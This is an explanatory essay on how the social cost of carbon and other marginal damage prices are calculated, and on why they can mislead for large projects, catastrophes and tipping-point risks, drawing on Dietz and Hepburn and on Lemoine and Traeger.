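# Why marginal damage prices fail for catastrophic changes, from carbon to AI

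## How a price per ton is calculated

A marginal damage price is the monetary value of the harm from one more small unit of an activity, with everything else held fixed. The best-known example is the social cost of carbon (SCC), the present value of the harm from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide in a given year. Economists use it to suggest how high a carbon tax should be, and regulators use it to weigh the benefits of rules that cut emissions. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) traces the agency's regular use of the SCC to 2008, when a federal appeals court sent back a fuel economy rule because the Department of Transportation had left out the value of lower emissions.

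The price is calculated for a small change in emissions within an assumed future. It can therefore mislead when applied to a change big enough to alter that future, such as a worldwide climate programme, an averted catastrophe or perhaps a single very powerful AI system.

### External costs and the corrective tax

An external cost is harm that falls on people other than those who decide on the activity. Suppose a cement works can make one more bag for $8 and sell it for $10, but the smoke does $3 of harm to people downwind. The owner gains $2 and the neighbours lose $3, so the owner makes the bag even though together they end up $1 worse off. A corrective tax (also called a Pigouvian tax, after the economist Arthur Pigou) charges the owner for the harm. A $3 tax raises the cost of that bag to $11, so the owner no longer makes it. Bags that cost less than $7 to make are still profitable after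 the tax, so the owner keeps making them. Some smoke therefore remains, as intended, because the tax is meant to stop only the output that is worth less than its full cost, including the harm.

Carbon dioxide is an extreme case, because almost none of the harm from a ton falls on whoever emits it. *Liabilities for the social cost of carbon* (Agarwala and Tol, 2026) describes the SCC as the Pigou tax that a "philosopher-queen-of-the-world" would impose. Such a ruler would count harm in every country. A government that counted only domestic harm would get a much lower figure, the national SCC, because most of the damage from any one country's emissions happens abroad. The global SCC is the sum of the national ones, and "SCC" without a qualifier normally means the global figure.

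In principle, the harm includes all effects on crops, health, flood damage, energy systems, conflict, migration and ecosystems, minus any benefits of warming. But the EPA concedes that anything its models leave out is counted as zero. The omissions include most damage from extreme weather and the possible sudden losses from crossing tipping points, so the agency thinks its estimates are probably too low.

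### The pulse method

To get from a ton of gas to a sum of money, economists use an integrated assessment model, which joins a simplified climate model to a simplified model of the world economy. Three such models, called DICE, FUND and PAGE, have dominated the field. The US government's first systematic estimates came from running all three, and the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2010) lists the steps. In slightly condensed form they are:

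1. Choose a baseline, meaning a path for world population, output and emissions over the coming centuries.
2. Run the model on the baseline and record the damage in each year.
3. Add a small pulse of emissions in one year and leave the rest of the emissions path alone.
4. Run the model again and record the damage in each later year.
5. Subtract the first stream of damage from the second.
6. Discount the differences back to the year of the pulse and add them up.
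7. Divide by the number of tons in the pulse.

In a simplified example, the pulse is one million tons, and climate damage occurs in only three years, 25, 50 and 75 years after the emission. Money amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Years after the pulse | Damage on the baseline | Damage with the pulse | Difference | Present value at 2% | Present value at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 500,000 | 500,020 | 20 | 12.2 | 7.5 |
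| 50 | 600,000 | 600,030 | 30 | 11.1 | 4.2 |
| 75 | 700,000 | 700,040 | 40 | 9.1 | 2.1 |
| Total | | | 90 | 32.4 | 13.8 |

Dividing by a million tons gives an SCC of about $32 at a discount rate of 2% and about $14 at 4%. If the baseline damages in the second column were ten times as large but the pulse still added 20, 30 and 40 million dollars, the SCC would be the same. The SCC measures how steeply damage rises with emissions at one point on one path, so it doesn't show how bad the path is.

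Real calculations repeat this many times. The Interagency Working Group ran its three models with five scenarios and three discount rates, out to 2300, and pooled the resulting 45 probability distributions. The EPA's 2023 estimates use newer components and carry the uncertainty in each one into the next, but the basic method is still to subtract the damages without an extra pulse of emissions from the damages with it.

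The price depends a good deal on the damage function, the formula that turns warming into lost money. In DICE and PAGE, the share of output lost depends on temperature alone. In FUND, it also depends on how fast the temperature rises, and people become less vulnerable as they grow richer. Agarwala and Tol make a similar assumption about income, which they give as the main reason for their unusually low social cost of carbon (SCC).

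### What a future dollar is worth

Step 6 requires a discount rate. The standard way to derive one starts from utility, a number for how well off a person is at a given level of consumption. An extra dollar normally adds less utility for a rich person than for a poor one, and the elasticity of marginal utility, written η, measures how fast that added utility falls as consumption rises. When η is 0, an extra dollar adds the same utility at every level of consumption. When η is 1, someone who consumes twice as much gets half as much utility from the extra dollar, and when η is 2, a quarter as much.

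There is also the utility discount rate, δ, which marks down future wellbeing each year simply for being in the future. Putting the two together gives the yearly rate at which future dollars lose value, the consumption discount rate. Economists call the formula the Ramsey equation, after Frank Ramsey:

consumption discount rate = δ + η × g

Here g is the yearly growth rate of consumption per person. If consumption grows by 2% a year and η is 2, the utility from an extra dollar falls by roughly 4% a year, and δ is added to that 4%.

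The value today of preventing the same physical damage in fifty years depends on how rich we assume the victims will be. If δ = 1%, η = 2 and consumption grows by 1% a year, the discount rate is 3%, and avoiding one dollar of that damage is worth 23 cents today. With growth of 2%, the rate is 5% and the value drops to 9 cents. With no growth, the rate is 1% and the value is 61 cents. If consumption shrank by 1% a year, the rate would be negative and the value would be about $1.65, because the victims would be poorer than we are.

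Faster growth can also raise the SCC, because a richer world has more to lose. When the Interagency Working Group held the discount rate constant, the scenarios with the highest output in 2100 gave the highest SCC in DICE and PAGE.

There are no agreed values for δ and η. The Interagency Working Group's review of the climate literature found that most papers put η between 0.5 and 3 and δ between 0 and 3% a year. The dispute is partly moral. Ramsey thought it "ethically indefensible" to count later generations for less. The British economist Nicholas Stern largely agreed, and in 2006 he used δ = 0.1%, η = 1 and growth of 1.3%, for a discount rate of 1.4%. Others prefer to infer the rate from what people do with their money, and they object that Stern's values imply households saving 93% of their income. The working group gave more weight to market behaviour and chose constant rates of 5%,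 3% and 2.5%, which gave an SCC for 2010 of $5, $21 and $35 per ton. It added a fourth value of $65, from the upper tail of the results at 3%, to represent worse-than-expected warming damage. The EPA later used the Ramsey equation with lower starting rates of 2.5%, 2% and 1.5%, and obtained $120, $190 and $340 per ton for emissions in 2020.

Current estimates of the social cost of carbon run from about $2 per ton of carbon dioxide in Agarwala and Tol ($7 per ton of carbon, divided by 3.67) to $1,800 in the highest case of *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus*, a 2025 paper whose lowest case is $26. In *Synthesis of Evidence Yields High Social Cost of Carbon*, Moore, Drupp and colleagues (2024) collected 1,823 published estimates with a mean of $132 and a median of $39. They then reweighted the estimates toward the model features and discount rates that surveyed experts favoured,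 which raised the mean to $284, with a 5–95% range of $32 to $874. In the US, Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"*, told agencies that the government no longer maintains a uniform estimate and that they would have "few to none" occasions to put a money value on greenhouse gas emissions.

Discounting accounts for more of the spread than any other single factor, about a quarter of the explained variance in the analysis by Moore and colleagues. *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon* also finds that discounting matters. In its regressions, raising δ by one percentage point lowers the SCC by $112 per ton of carbon, or about $31 per ton of carbon dioxide, and raising η lowers it too.

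### What the calculation holds fixed

The two model runs differ by one pulse of emissions. Everything else has to stay the same, or nearly so, for the comparison to give a valid price per ton. In particular, the method holds fixed the growth path, relative prices and everyone else's behaviour.

The discount rate depends on the economy's growth rate, g. Some models let damage feed back into the economy (in DICE, warming reduces investment as well as consumption), but a single pulse of emissions changes world output so little that g stays practically the same. A change that made the whole world noticeably richer or poorer would alter the discount rate as well as the damage, and the economists Simon Dietz and Cameron Hepburn criticize marginal prices on this point.

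The calculation values a lost harvest at baseline food prices. That seems safe when the loss is tiny, but it would be much less safe if the loss made food scarce, because each remaining ton of grain would then be worth more. Some models let the prices of environmental goods rise along the baseline because people cannot easily replace them with manufactured ones, and Moore and colleagues find that this raises the SCC by roughly half. Even in those models, the pulse is too small to move prices appreciably.

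In step 3, the analyst adds the pulse and holds everyone else's emissions fixed. But a country that burns less coal may push down the world price of coal, and other countries may then burn more. The SCC does not include that response, so an analyst who expects one has to correct the number of tons before multiplying by the price.

These assumptions are easy to accept for an ordinary regulation. Suppose a rule removes 5 million tons in 2030. At the EPA's middle value for that year, $230 per ton, the benefit is $1.15 billion in 2030, or about $940 million discounted back ten years at 2%. The Interagency Working Group cites a 2009 projection that world emissions would be 35.6 billion tons in 2020. Five million tons is about one part in 7,000 of that, too little to noticeably change anyone's income growth or any price on the world market.

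In the same document, the Interagency Working Group limits its estimates to regulatory actions with "small, or 'marginal,' impacts on cumulative global emissions", which it says includes most federal rules. It justifies multiplying tons by a fixed price by arguing that damage per ton is roughly constant close to the baseline. The group calls it a separate question whether the SCC is the right tool for a policy with a large effect on cumulative emissions, and declines to answer it.

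### Every emitter is small

The SCC is still useful for climate policy despite this limit, because climate change comes from an enormous number of separate decisions, almost none of them large. A power station that emits 10 million tons a year contributes less than 0.03% of the world total, too little to change the path of the climate or the economy. For its owner, the harm from one more ton is therefore a fixed amount, and a tax equal to that amount supplies the right incentive. If the tax is $50, an owner who can avoid a ton for $30 will do so, and one whose cheapest option costs $80 will emit and pay. Neither owner needs to know the total value of stopping climate change. If every emitter in the world faces the same tax, emissions may fall a great deal even though each decision is marginal.

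The argument needs the price to come from the right path. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, which presents the 2023 version of DICE, defines the SCC as a derivative, the change in the model's measure of welfare per ton emitted in a given year. Its value therefore depends on the path on which it is calculated. For 2020, the model gives $66 per ton on the baseline path. It gives $50 on the path that best balances the cost of cutting emissions against the damage avoided, because each extra ton does less damage in a cooler world. With warming limited to 2 °C, the price is $76, because the limit works like a sudden jump in damage at that temperature. The EPA warns against confusing the cost of reaching a chosen target with an estimate of damage.

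Suppose a government charges the baseline price of $66 and the whole world responds. An owner who can avoid a ton for $60 will spend the money. But with everyone else cutting too, that ton would have done only around $50 of harm, so about $10 is wasted. The correct tax is therefore the price on the path that results after people react to the tax, and finding that path requires solving the model for the whole world first. The size of the error from using the wrong path depends partly on the discount rate. In *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus*, with the more severe of its two damage functions, moving from a 1.5 °C path to a 3 °C path raises the SCC from $84 to $110 when the discount rate is high, and from $910 to $1,800 when it is low.

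When the path is right, I think the defence holds for taxing ordinary emitters, but it doesn't extend to valuing the whole programme. In DICE, the first tons cut avert about $66 of harm each and the last about $50, so multiplying all the tons by either price gives the wrong total.

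## Testing whether a change is too large for a marginal price

A worldwide climate programme would reduce the harm from each further ton and also change people's wealth in the years when its benefits arrive. Economists who advise governments on dams, roads and power stations had trouble with the second of these effects in the early 1970s. In their standard method, discounted cash flow (DCF), the analyst lists a project's net benefits year by year, discounts each at a rate fixed in advance, and adds them up. A project passes if the total, its net present value, is positive.

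In 1972 Partha Dasgupta, Stephen Marglin and Amartya Sen set out this method in *Guidelines for Project Evaluation*, a manual for the United Nations' industrial development agency. They acknowledged that they had assumed a "small" project, one whose net benefits are small relative to the country's total consumption. They left open what rule should replace the usual one when that assumption is false, and whether keeping the usual rule would lead to "serious errors". They tried only one rough calculation, for a project with a one-off benefit. Arnold Harberger had briefly raised the same difficulty a year earlier.

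Economists developed methods for a narrower problem, a project so large in its own market that it changes the price of its output. Suppose a dam raises a region's electricity supply from 100 units to 200, and the price falls from $10 to $6. The extra 100 units are worth $1,000 at the old price and $600 at the new one. Buyers would have paid almost $10 for the first extra unit but only $6 for the last, so if demand falls in a straight line, the extra units are worth $800 to them. *Project Appraisal and Planning Twenty Years On* (Little and Mirrlees, 1990) still recommends this kind of "surplus" calculation for large projects, as did their 1974 manual. Martin Weitzman gave the method a firmer basis in *Consumer's Surplus as an Exact Approximation When Prices Are Appropriately Deflated*, proving that, with a suitable price index, it captures the first two terms of a series for a consumer's willingness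 to pay. David Starrett devoted one part of his 1988 textbook to large projects, with chapters on exact measures, surplus approximations and practical methods.

A project that changes the growth of total consumption raises a different problem, because it changes the value of a dollar. Dietz and Hepburn (2013), in *Benefit-cost analysis of non-marginal climate and energy projects*, took up the two questions from 1972 for this case. In an earlier version of the work, *On non-marginal cost-benefit analysis* (2010), they found it surprising that few economists had done so since 1972, because large projects are easy to think of and the 1972 manual had suggested one, the Aswan dam in Egypt.

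### When the money total and the welfare total agree

Let c be consumption per person in a given year without the project, and let Δ be the project's net benefit per person in that year, which is negative during construction. The welfare test compares utility with and without the project:

welfare difference = sum over years of [u(c + Δ) − u(c)] ÷ (1 + δ)^t

DCF adds up money instead:

DCF = sum over years of Δ ÷ (1 + r)^t

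Here t is the number of years from now, δ is the utility discount rate and r is the consumption discount rate. For now, population is constant.

By Dietz and Hepburn's Proposition 1, the two totals always have the same sign when u(c + Δ) equals u(c) + u′(c) × Δ. Here u′(c) is marginal utility, the utility from one more dollar at consumption c. The right-hand side is the first-order Taylor approximation, a straight line from the starting point, so every dollar of the benefit adds as much utility as the first.

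The proof uses the link between the two discount rates that underlies the Ramsey equation. Over t years it is

1 ÷ (1 + r)^t = [marginal utility in year t ÷ marginal utility today] ÷ (1 + δ)^t

Putting this into the DCF formula multiplies each year's benefit by that year's marginal utility. If the straight-line approximation is exact, each product equals that year's gain in utility, and DCF equals the welfare difference divided by today's marginal utility. DCF and the welfare difference then have the same sign, because today's marginal utility is positive.

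A similar condition holds in the more general model of Dreze and Stern (1987). In *The Theory of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, they define a good's shadow price as the change in social welfare when the public sector supplies one more unit of it. An analyst can value a project's inputs and outputs at these prices, or trace all the project's effects and compare the world with and without it. Both methods give the same answer for a small project, because profit at shadow prices is a first-order measure of the change in welfare. Green and Sheshinski similarly warn, in *Approximating the efficiency gain of tax reforms*, that linear approximations can be inaccurate when a tax reform is large.

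### How large the error is

The exact change in utility is the straight-line value plus a remainder, which Dietz and Hepburn write as Ω. With log utility, the case η = 1, the remainder is

Ω = −½(Δ/c)² + ⅓(Δ/c)³ − ¼(Δ/c)⁴ + …

When Δ is fairly small compared with c, the first term dominates. The marginal value is Δ/c, which overstates a gain by a fraction of about Δ/(2c). For a one-off gain of 10% of consumption, the marginal value is 0.100 and the true value is log 1.1, or about 0.095, so the overestimate is about 5%.

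For other values of η, the same calculation gives an overestimate of roughly η/2 times Δ/c. At η = 2, a gain of 10% is overvalued by 10%. At η = 0, every dollar adds the same utility, so there is no error for a project of any size. This exception has little practical use because, according to Dietz and Hepburn, very few economists would put their central estimate of η much below 0.5.

The formula implies that an analyst who uses η = 2 and accepts an error of 1% can use a marginal price for changes of up to about 1% of consumption in any year. The ordinary regulation from the previous section, with its benefit of $1.15 billion, is far below this limit. Even if the whole benefit arrived in one year, in a world economy of $70 trillion, the marginal price would overestimate it by about $19,000.

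The 1% tolerance needs care, though, because net present value is often a small difference between large costs and large benefits. Marginal valuation on the path without the project overstates gains and understates costs, and both errors inflate net present value. Dietz and Hepburn point out that annual errors of only a percentage point or two could lead to the wrong verdict on a project with fairly high benefits over several decades.

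The marginal value is too low for losses. The table starts from consumption of 1, where marginal utility is also 1, so the marginal value of a loss equals the share of consumption lost.

| Share of consumption lost | Marginal value of the loss | True loss of utility, η = 1 | True loss of utility, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.105 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1 |
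| 90% | 0.90 | 2.30 | 9 |

For a 1% loss, the choice of method hardly matters. For a 90% loss, the marginal value is about two-fifths of the true loss with log utility and one-tenth of it with η = 2. The marginal value cannot exceed 1, but when η is 1 or more, the true loss grows without limit as the share lost approaches 100%. The rough calculation in the 1972 manual used the utility function −10,000/c, which has η = 2, the same curvature as the last column.

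Very large gains produce the opposite mistake, an overestimate. If consumption rises tenfold, from 1 to 10, valuing the gain at the initial marginal utility of 1 gives 9. The true gain in utility is 2.30 with log utility and 0.9 with η = 2.

### A check with two paths

An analyst can often find out whether the error matters without knowing its size. Utility rises more and more slowly as consumption grows, so for any change Δ, whether a gain or a loss,

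u′(c + Δ) × Δ ≤ u(c + Δ) − u(c) ≤ u′(c) × Δ

A gain of Δ raises utility by at most Δ times marginal utility before the gain, and by at least Δ times marginal utility after it. Both bounds also hold when Δ is negative. Discounting each year's bounds at δ and adding them up gives bounds on the welfare difference the project makes. The upper bound is DCF with the marginal utilities of the path without the project, and the lower bound is DCF with those of the path with it.

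These bounds are in units of utility. To express each total in today's dollars, the analyst divides by today's marginal utility on the same path. The divisor may differ between the paths, but it is positive on both, so the conversion doesn't change the signs.

A project lowers welfare if its DCF is negative on the path without the project, and raises welfare if its DCF is positive on the path with it. The two figures can differ in sign only when DCF is positive without the project and negative with it, and then the analyst has to compute the welfare difference directly.

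Suppose consumption would be $100 per person in each of two periods. A project costs $20 per person in the first period and pays a benefit in the second. Utility is logarithmic and δ is zero.

| Benefit in the second period | DCF, path without the project | DCF, path with the project | Welfare difference | Verdict from the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $18 | −$2.0 | −$7.8 | −0.058 | Reject |
| $24 | +$4.0 | −$4.5 | −0.008 | Undecided |
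| $30 | +$10.0 | −$1.5 | +0.039 | Undecided |
| $36 | +$16.0 | +$1.2 | +0.084 | Accept |

Ordinary discounted cash flow (DCF) analysis approves a project that costs $20 now and returns $24 later, even though it makes people worse off. Without the project there is no growth, so the discount rate is zero and the benefit exceeds the cost. But the project creates growth, from $80 in the first period to $124 in the second, and the discount rate on that path is 55%. Neither rate is right for the project as a whole. If the benefit were $30, using the higher rate would lead to the opposite mistake of rejecting a good project.

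For moderately large changes, averaging the two bounds works well, much as a surplus calculation does for electricity. With log utility, the bounds for a 10% gain in consumption are 0.100 and 0.091, and their average, 0.0955, is very close to the true value of 0.0953. The average is inaccurate for catastrophes. If someone loses 90% of their consumption, the loss is 0.9 when valued at their marginal utility before the change and 9 when valued at their marginal utility after it. The average, 4.95, is more than twice the true loss of 2.30.

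The check takes the stream of net benefits as given, so it can't detect an error in the cost of a dam or in a forecast of climate damage. It gives a bound only if both discount rates come from the same utility function and from the two paths the analyst is comparing, which rules out a rate from the bond market or from a third path.

### Turning welfare back into money

When the check is undecided, or when the analyst needs an amount as well as a verdict, Dietz and Hepburn return to the welfare model. They first compute total discounted utility with and without the project and subtract. The result, ΔV, is in units of utility, so they then ask how much extra consumption today would raise welfare by the same amount. Their formula is

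net present value = n₀ × [u⁻¹(ΔV/n₀ + u(c₀)) − c₀]

where n₀ is today's population, c₀ is today's consumption per person and u⁻¹ turns a level of utility back into a level of consumption. In words, the analyst adds each person's share of the welfare gain to today's utility, finds the consumption that would produce that higher utility, and subtracts actual consumption.

This conversion can greatly enlarge the figure because the equivalent benefit arrives all at once, in the present, and each additional dollar adds less utility than the one before. Matching a large welfare gain therefore takes a disproportionately large sum.

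In one example, a costless project adds $10 per person to a constant income of $100 in each of ten later years, with δ at zero and a stable population. Income does not grow without the project, so the discount rate on that path is zero and the project's DCF value is $100 per person, the sum of the ten gains.

| Measure, in dollars per person | η = 1 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| DCF on the path without the project | 100 | 100 |
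| Welfare gain at today's marginal utility | 95 | 91 |
| One-off gift today that raises welfare as much | 159 | 1,000 |
| Most that people would pay this year for the project | 61 | 48 |

The second row shows the Taylor error, which subtracts 5 or 9 dollars. The third row shows the result of Dietz and Hepburn's formula, which is well above DCF even though DCF overstates the welfare gain. At η = 2, if the gain lasts for an eleventh year, no gift is large enough, because utility has a ceiling that even unlimited consumption in a single year can't pass. Dietz and Hepburn note in a footnote that when η is above 1, the conversion works only if the welfare gain leaves today's utility below that ceiling.

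The last row shows how much people would give up this year to get the same welfare gain. For a marginal project, the gift and the payment would be almost equal. Here they are far apart, and the size of the gift also depends on how long the "present" lasts. With log utility, spreading the gift over two years reduces it from $159 to $122. So the welfare difference determines whether the project is worth doing, but no single amount of money is the correct measure of that difference. Dietz and Hepburn call their figure the "true" net present value, which is accurate only for their way of converting utility into dollars.

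### A global emissions programme

The first application uses the 2008 version of the DICE model to evaluate a project that holds atmospheric carbon dioxide at 420 parts per million, 1.5 times the preindustrial level. The calculation runs from 2005 to 2205. People pay to cut emissions in the early decades and gain from lower climate damage later.

Dietz and Hepburn compare their welfare-based value with three discounted cash flow (DCF) figures, each using discount rates from a different consumption path. The first path has uncontrolled emissions and the resulting damage, and the second has the programme in place. The third is a "utopian" path on which emissions continue but do no harm. Nobody expects that path to happen, but many earlier studies took their discount rate from it because it continues the past growth trend.

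With δ at 1% a year, the methods give exactly the same value at η = 0, as expected. At η = 0.5, the gap between DCF and the welfare-based value is $25 trillion, roughly 30% of the programme's value. For comparison, Dietz and Hepburn put world output at about $70 trillion a year. At η = 1, the welfare-based value is slightly positive, while DCF gives a negative value along both the path with the programme and the utopian path. Above η = 1.5, the programme's value is negative under all the methods.

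DCF gives the lower figure throughout, despite the rule that marginal valuation overstates gains, because the welfare gain is converted into present consumption. The inequality behind the two-path check means that DCF on the path without the programme cannot be less than the welfare gain valued at today's marginal utility. If DCF is still below the welfare-based value, the conversion must have raised that value by more than the Taylor error reduced it. Part of the $25 trillion therefore depends on expressing the gain as a one-off addition to present consumption, and a willingness-to-pay measure would give a smaller figure.

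The conversion never changes a sign, so the wrong signs at η = 1 don't depend on it. But they are weak evidence that DCF would mislead a government in practice, because the programme's value at η = 1 is close to zero, and Dietz and Hepburn place limited confidence in such small net benefits from an uncertain model. An analyst who ran the two-path check would also have found a positive figure without the programme and a negative one with it, and would have known not to rely on either.

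The choice of η also matters more than the choice of method in this case. The figures at η = 0.5 imply a value of a little over $80 trillion, nearly all of which disappears at η = 1. This drop is about three times the $25 trillion error from using DCF.

Other assumptions widen the gap. With δ at zero, the welfare-based value rises steeply between η = 0 and η = 1, while all three DCF figures fall. Dietz and Hepburn also double DICE's climate sensitivity (the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) from 3 °C to 6 °C. The programme's value then rises with η at first, even when δ is 1%. They suggest that the programme may now reduce inequality between periods, because many later periods gain from what several earlier ones pay, and a higher η gives more weight to equality. A harsher damage function also produces large errors.

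At very high values of η, the error in dollars shrinks again because, in a growing economy, a high η discounts later benefits so heavily that their present value is small. The straight-line approximation's proportional error still grows with η.

### A dam in Laos

Their second application is the Nam Theun II hydroelectric dam in Laos, built from 2005 to 2010. A World Bank appraisal estimated that its yearly net benefits would range from about −$240 million during construction to $250 million in operation. Total consumption in Laos was about $2.5 billion, so the dam cost roughly a tenth of that in its most expensive year.

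Dietz and Hepburn projected Laos's growth from its 1984–2008 trend and added the dam's costs and benefits. With δ at 1%, DCF was noticeably inaccurate for η up to 1.5 but led to the right decision. For η between 3 and 3.75, it led either to a false approval on the path without the dam or to a false rejection on the path with it. These are the two errors that the check allows for.

Those values of η are high. The US working group found that most climate papers use values from 0.5 to 3, and the verdict starts to change only at the top of that range, although some economists argue for values up to 4. As in the climate case, the verdict changes only where the project's value is near zero. The calculation subtracts construction costs from Lao consumption as they arise. To the extent that foreign lenders financed the dam, people in Laos would have given up less at the start and repaid more later,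 which would make the dam less disruptive than its size suggests. The World Bank's figures also leave out any lasting boost to the country's growth, which would make the dam more disruptive.

Even so, the example shows that a project can be non-marginal without being global. The same dam in a country with a hundred times the consumption would cost about 0.1% of consumption at the peak, and DCF would work well.

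### When the population is growing

A higher η normally lowers the value of a project that costs money now and pays off in a richer future. Dietz and Hepburn's Proposition 2 gives two conditions that must both hold for a higher η to raise that value in a two-period model, starting from η = 0. Population must grow faster than the utility discount rate, so that the later period counts for more than the present one. The benefit must also be so large that the equivalent gift today would leave present people richer than future people are with the project.

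For example, suppose the population doubles between the two periods and δ is zero. Consumption per person would be $100 now and $110 later. The project costs $10 per person now and adds $100 per person later. At η = 0 its value is $190 per person alive today. At η = 1 the value rises to $228, because each extra dollar given to people alive today helps them less as they get richer, so it takes a larger gift to match the project's benefit.

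The climate case meets both conditions when δ is zero, which is why the value of the programme rises steeply. In Laos, the population grows fast enough to meet the first condition even when δ is 1%, but the dam is too small to meet the second.

### What the model leaves out

Dietz and Hepburn's model uses a single representative consumer, so a 1% fall in total consumption means that everyone loses 1%. The average loss of utility is then 0.010. If incomes start out equal and 2% of people lose half of what they have, total consumption also falls by 1%, but the average loss of utility is 0.014 with log utility and 0.020 with η = 2. A dam that looks marginal relative to national consumption may therefore not be marginal for the people whose valley it floods.

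Dietz and Hepburn's method also leaves out relative prices, and they recommend a model with separate sectors when a project is likely to change those prices much. The method values one project at a time, although a government may face several large ones. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck study this problem for catastrophes.

For catastrophes, the model's most serious omission is risk, since every path in it is certain. Little and Mirrlees correct for risk by subtracting an amount from a project's expected profit that depends on how closely the profit moves with national income. They expect this adjustment to be small in most cases because national income doesn't vary much. This is reasonable for ordinary booms and slumps, but much less so for a project that might itself cause or prevent a collapse. A one-in-a-million chance of losing nearly everything reduces expected consumption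 very little, so a test based on expected consumption would treat it as marginal however bad the collapse would be.

### Back to the single ton

Part of Dietz and Hepburn's criticism is about carbon prices. By their count, 62 of the 103 estimates in Richard Tol's 2005 review set the discount rate without considering how cutting emissions would affect growth. They object that the US working group did the same in 2010, even though its models could have calculated the rate from growth.

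This criticism goes too far when applied to the price of a single ton. The first-order approximation is very accurate for a change that small, so the small-emitter defence still holds.

The price still has to be calculated on the right path, with the right growth rate. Suppose growth would be 2% a year without climate damage and 1.8% with it. If δ is 1% and η is 1, the discount rates are 3% and 2.8%, and a dollar of harm in a hundred years is worth about 20% more at the lower rate. An economist who takes the discount rate from the undamaged path will set the tax too low if the damage occurs. A fixed discount rate has a similar weakness when an analyst applies it to scenarios with different growth, as the working group did. It can match the Ramsey equation in all of them only if δ or η changes between scenarios.

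The criticism applies fully when an analyst multiplies the price by all the tons cut in a worldwide programme, because together the cuts change both the value of a dollar and the harm per ton. The analyst could still find the total in small steps, recalculating the path after each cut and adding up the gains in utility, but it is simpler to compare the complete paths with and without the programme. For global climate policy, Dietz and Hepburn see "little excuse" for using marginal methods instead, because integrated assessment models already contain everything required for the comparison.

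## Pricing a small change in the chance of a large loss

An emitter who releases one more ton of carbon dioxide only slightly changes the odds of a climate catastrophe. That small change can have a price per unit even when the catastrophe itself is far too large to price that way. This is the best defence of marginal pricing against the problem of very large losses.

### Expected welfare is linear in probability

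Let V₀ be total discounted utility if a catastrophe does not happen, V₁ total discounted utility if it does, and p the chance that it happens. Then

expected welfare = (1 − p) × V₀ + p × V₁ = V₀ − p × (V₀ − V₁)

Raising p by one percentage point lowers expected welfare by 1% of the gap between V₀ and V₁, whether p starts at 1% or at 60%. The straight-line error from the previous section doesn't arise, because expected welfare really is a straight line in p. The falling value of a dollar still matters, but only inside the gap V₀ − V₁, which the analyst finds by comparing whole outcomes. Dividing by today's marginal utility turns the result into money:

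price per unit = (change in probability per unit) × (V₀ − V₁) ÷ (marginal utility today)

Suppose someone who consumes $50,000 a year faces a one-in-a-million chance of losing 90% of it for one year. The expected loss of money is 4.5 cents. The utility loss in the earlier table is 2.30 with log utility and 9 with η = 2, so the correct price of the risk is 11.5 cents or 45 cents. The hazard price includes this difference, which a test based on expected consumption leaves out.

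The formula works only if the analyst knows how much one unit changes the probability, the unit leaves V₀ and V₁ almost unchanged, and the resulting payment is small compared with the payer's wealth.

### A threshold at an unknown point

Suppose a loss of $100 trillion will occur at some point in the next 1,000 billion tons of emissions. If everyone knew the exact point, there would be no useful price per ton, because a single ton would do all the harm. A price becomes possible when nobody knows the point. If every point is equally likely, each ton has a one in 1,000 billion chance of triggering the loss, so its expected cost is $100. A power station that emits 10 million tons has a one in 100,000 chance of triggering it, so its expected harm is $1 billion, which equals its tons multiplied by the price.

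The price depends heavily on where people think the threshold is. If they are sure it lies in the last 100 billion tons, the price is zero for the first 900 billion and $1,000 for each ton after that. The average is still $100 per ton, but charging that for every ton would be too much for the first 900 billion and far too little for the rest.

The price also changes as tons are emitted safely. Suppose someone starts out thinking the threshold is equally likely to be at any point. After 500 billion safe tons, they know it must lie within the remaining 500 billion, so the price of the next ton is $200. After 900 billion safe tons the price is $1,000, the same as for someone who always placed the threshold in the last 100 billion tons. A long safe record therefore raises the price of the next ton if the threshold certainly exists. If there may be no threshold, the safe record also makes its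 absence more likely, so the price rises more slowly.

These prices are calculated as if each ton were the last, but other people will keep emitting after it. Suppose the threshold lies somewhere between 900 and 1,000 billion tons. If the world will stop at 950 billion, a ton emitted today raises the final total by one ton, so its price is $1,000 (before discounting), even if the total is still below 900 billion when it is emitted. If the world will pass 1,000 billion regardless, the loss is certain and today's ton only brings it forward. At 40 billion tons a year and a discount rate of 2%, bringing a $100 trillion loss forward by a year costs $2 trillion, or $50 for each of that year's tons, valued at the time of the loss. The correct hazard price therefore requires a forecast of the whole emissions path.

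### Carbon taxes with a tipping point

Climate economists have built this reasoning into the models that produce the social cost of carbon. They define a tipping point as an irreversible change in how the climate behaves once the temperature crosses a threshold. Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, add a tipping point to one such model, DICE. They first solve for the best policy after tipping and the resulting welfare, V₁. They then use V₁ to solve for the best policy before tipping, when each year carries some chance h of crossing the threshold.

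The possibility of tipping in the next period changes the cost of an extra ton in two ways:

- **Marginal hazard effect:** the ton raises h, which costs (rise in h) × (V₀ − V₁). This is the hazard price.
- **Differential welfare impact:** the ton may do more harm in a tipped climate than in the present one. The expected extra harm is h × (harm of the ton after tipping − harm of the ton before tipping).

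Only the marginal hazard effect disappears when people cannot influence the chance of tipping.

For the threshold itself, Lemoine and Traeger assume that every temperature between the highest one reached so far and an upper limit is equally likely. The chance of crossing it during a further rise is then

h = (rise in temperature) ÷ (upper limit − highest temperature so far)

Their main runs put the limit at 4.27 °C above the 1900 level. A further tenth of a degree brings a 3% chance of tipping when warming is at 1 °C, and an 8% chance at 3 °C. Temperatures the world has already reached bring no chance of tipping, so the marginal hazard effect drops to zero as soon as warming stops. If temperature responded to emissions at once, this drop would make it worth holding the temperature at the highest safe level for decades. Real warming lags behind emissions, which largely removes that option.

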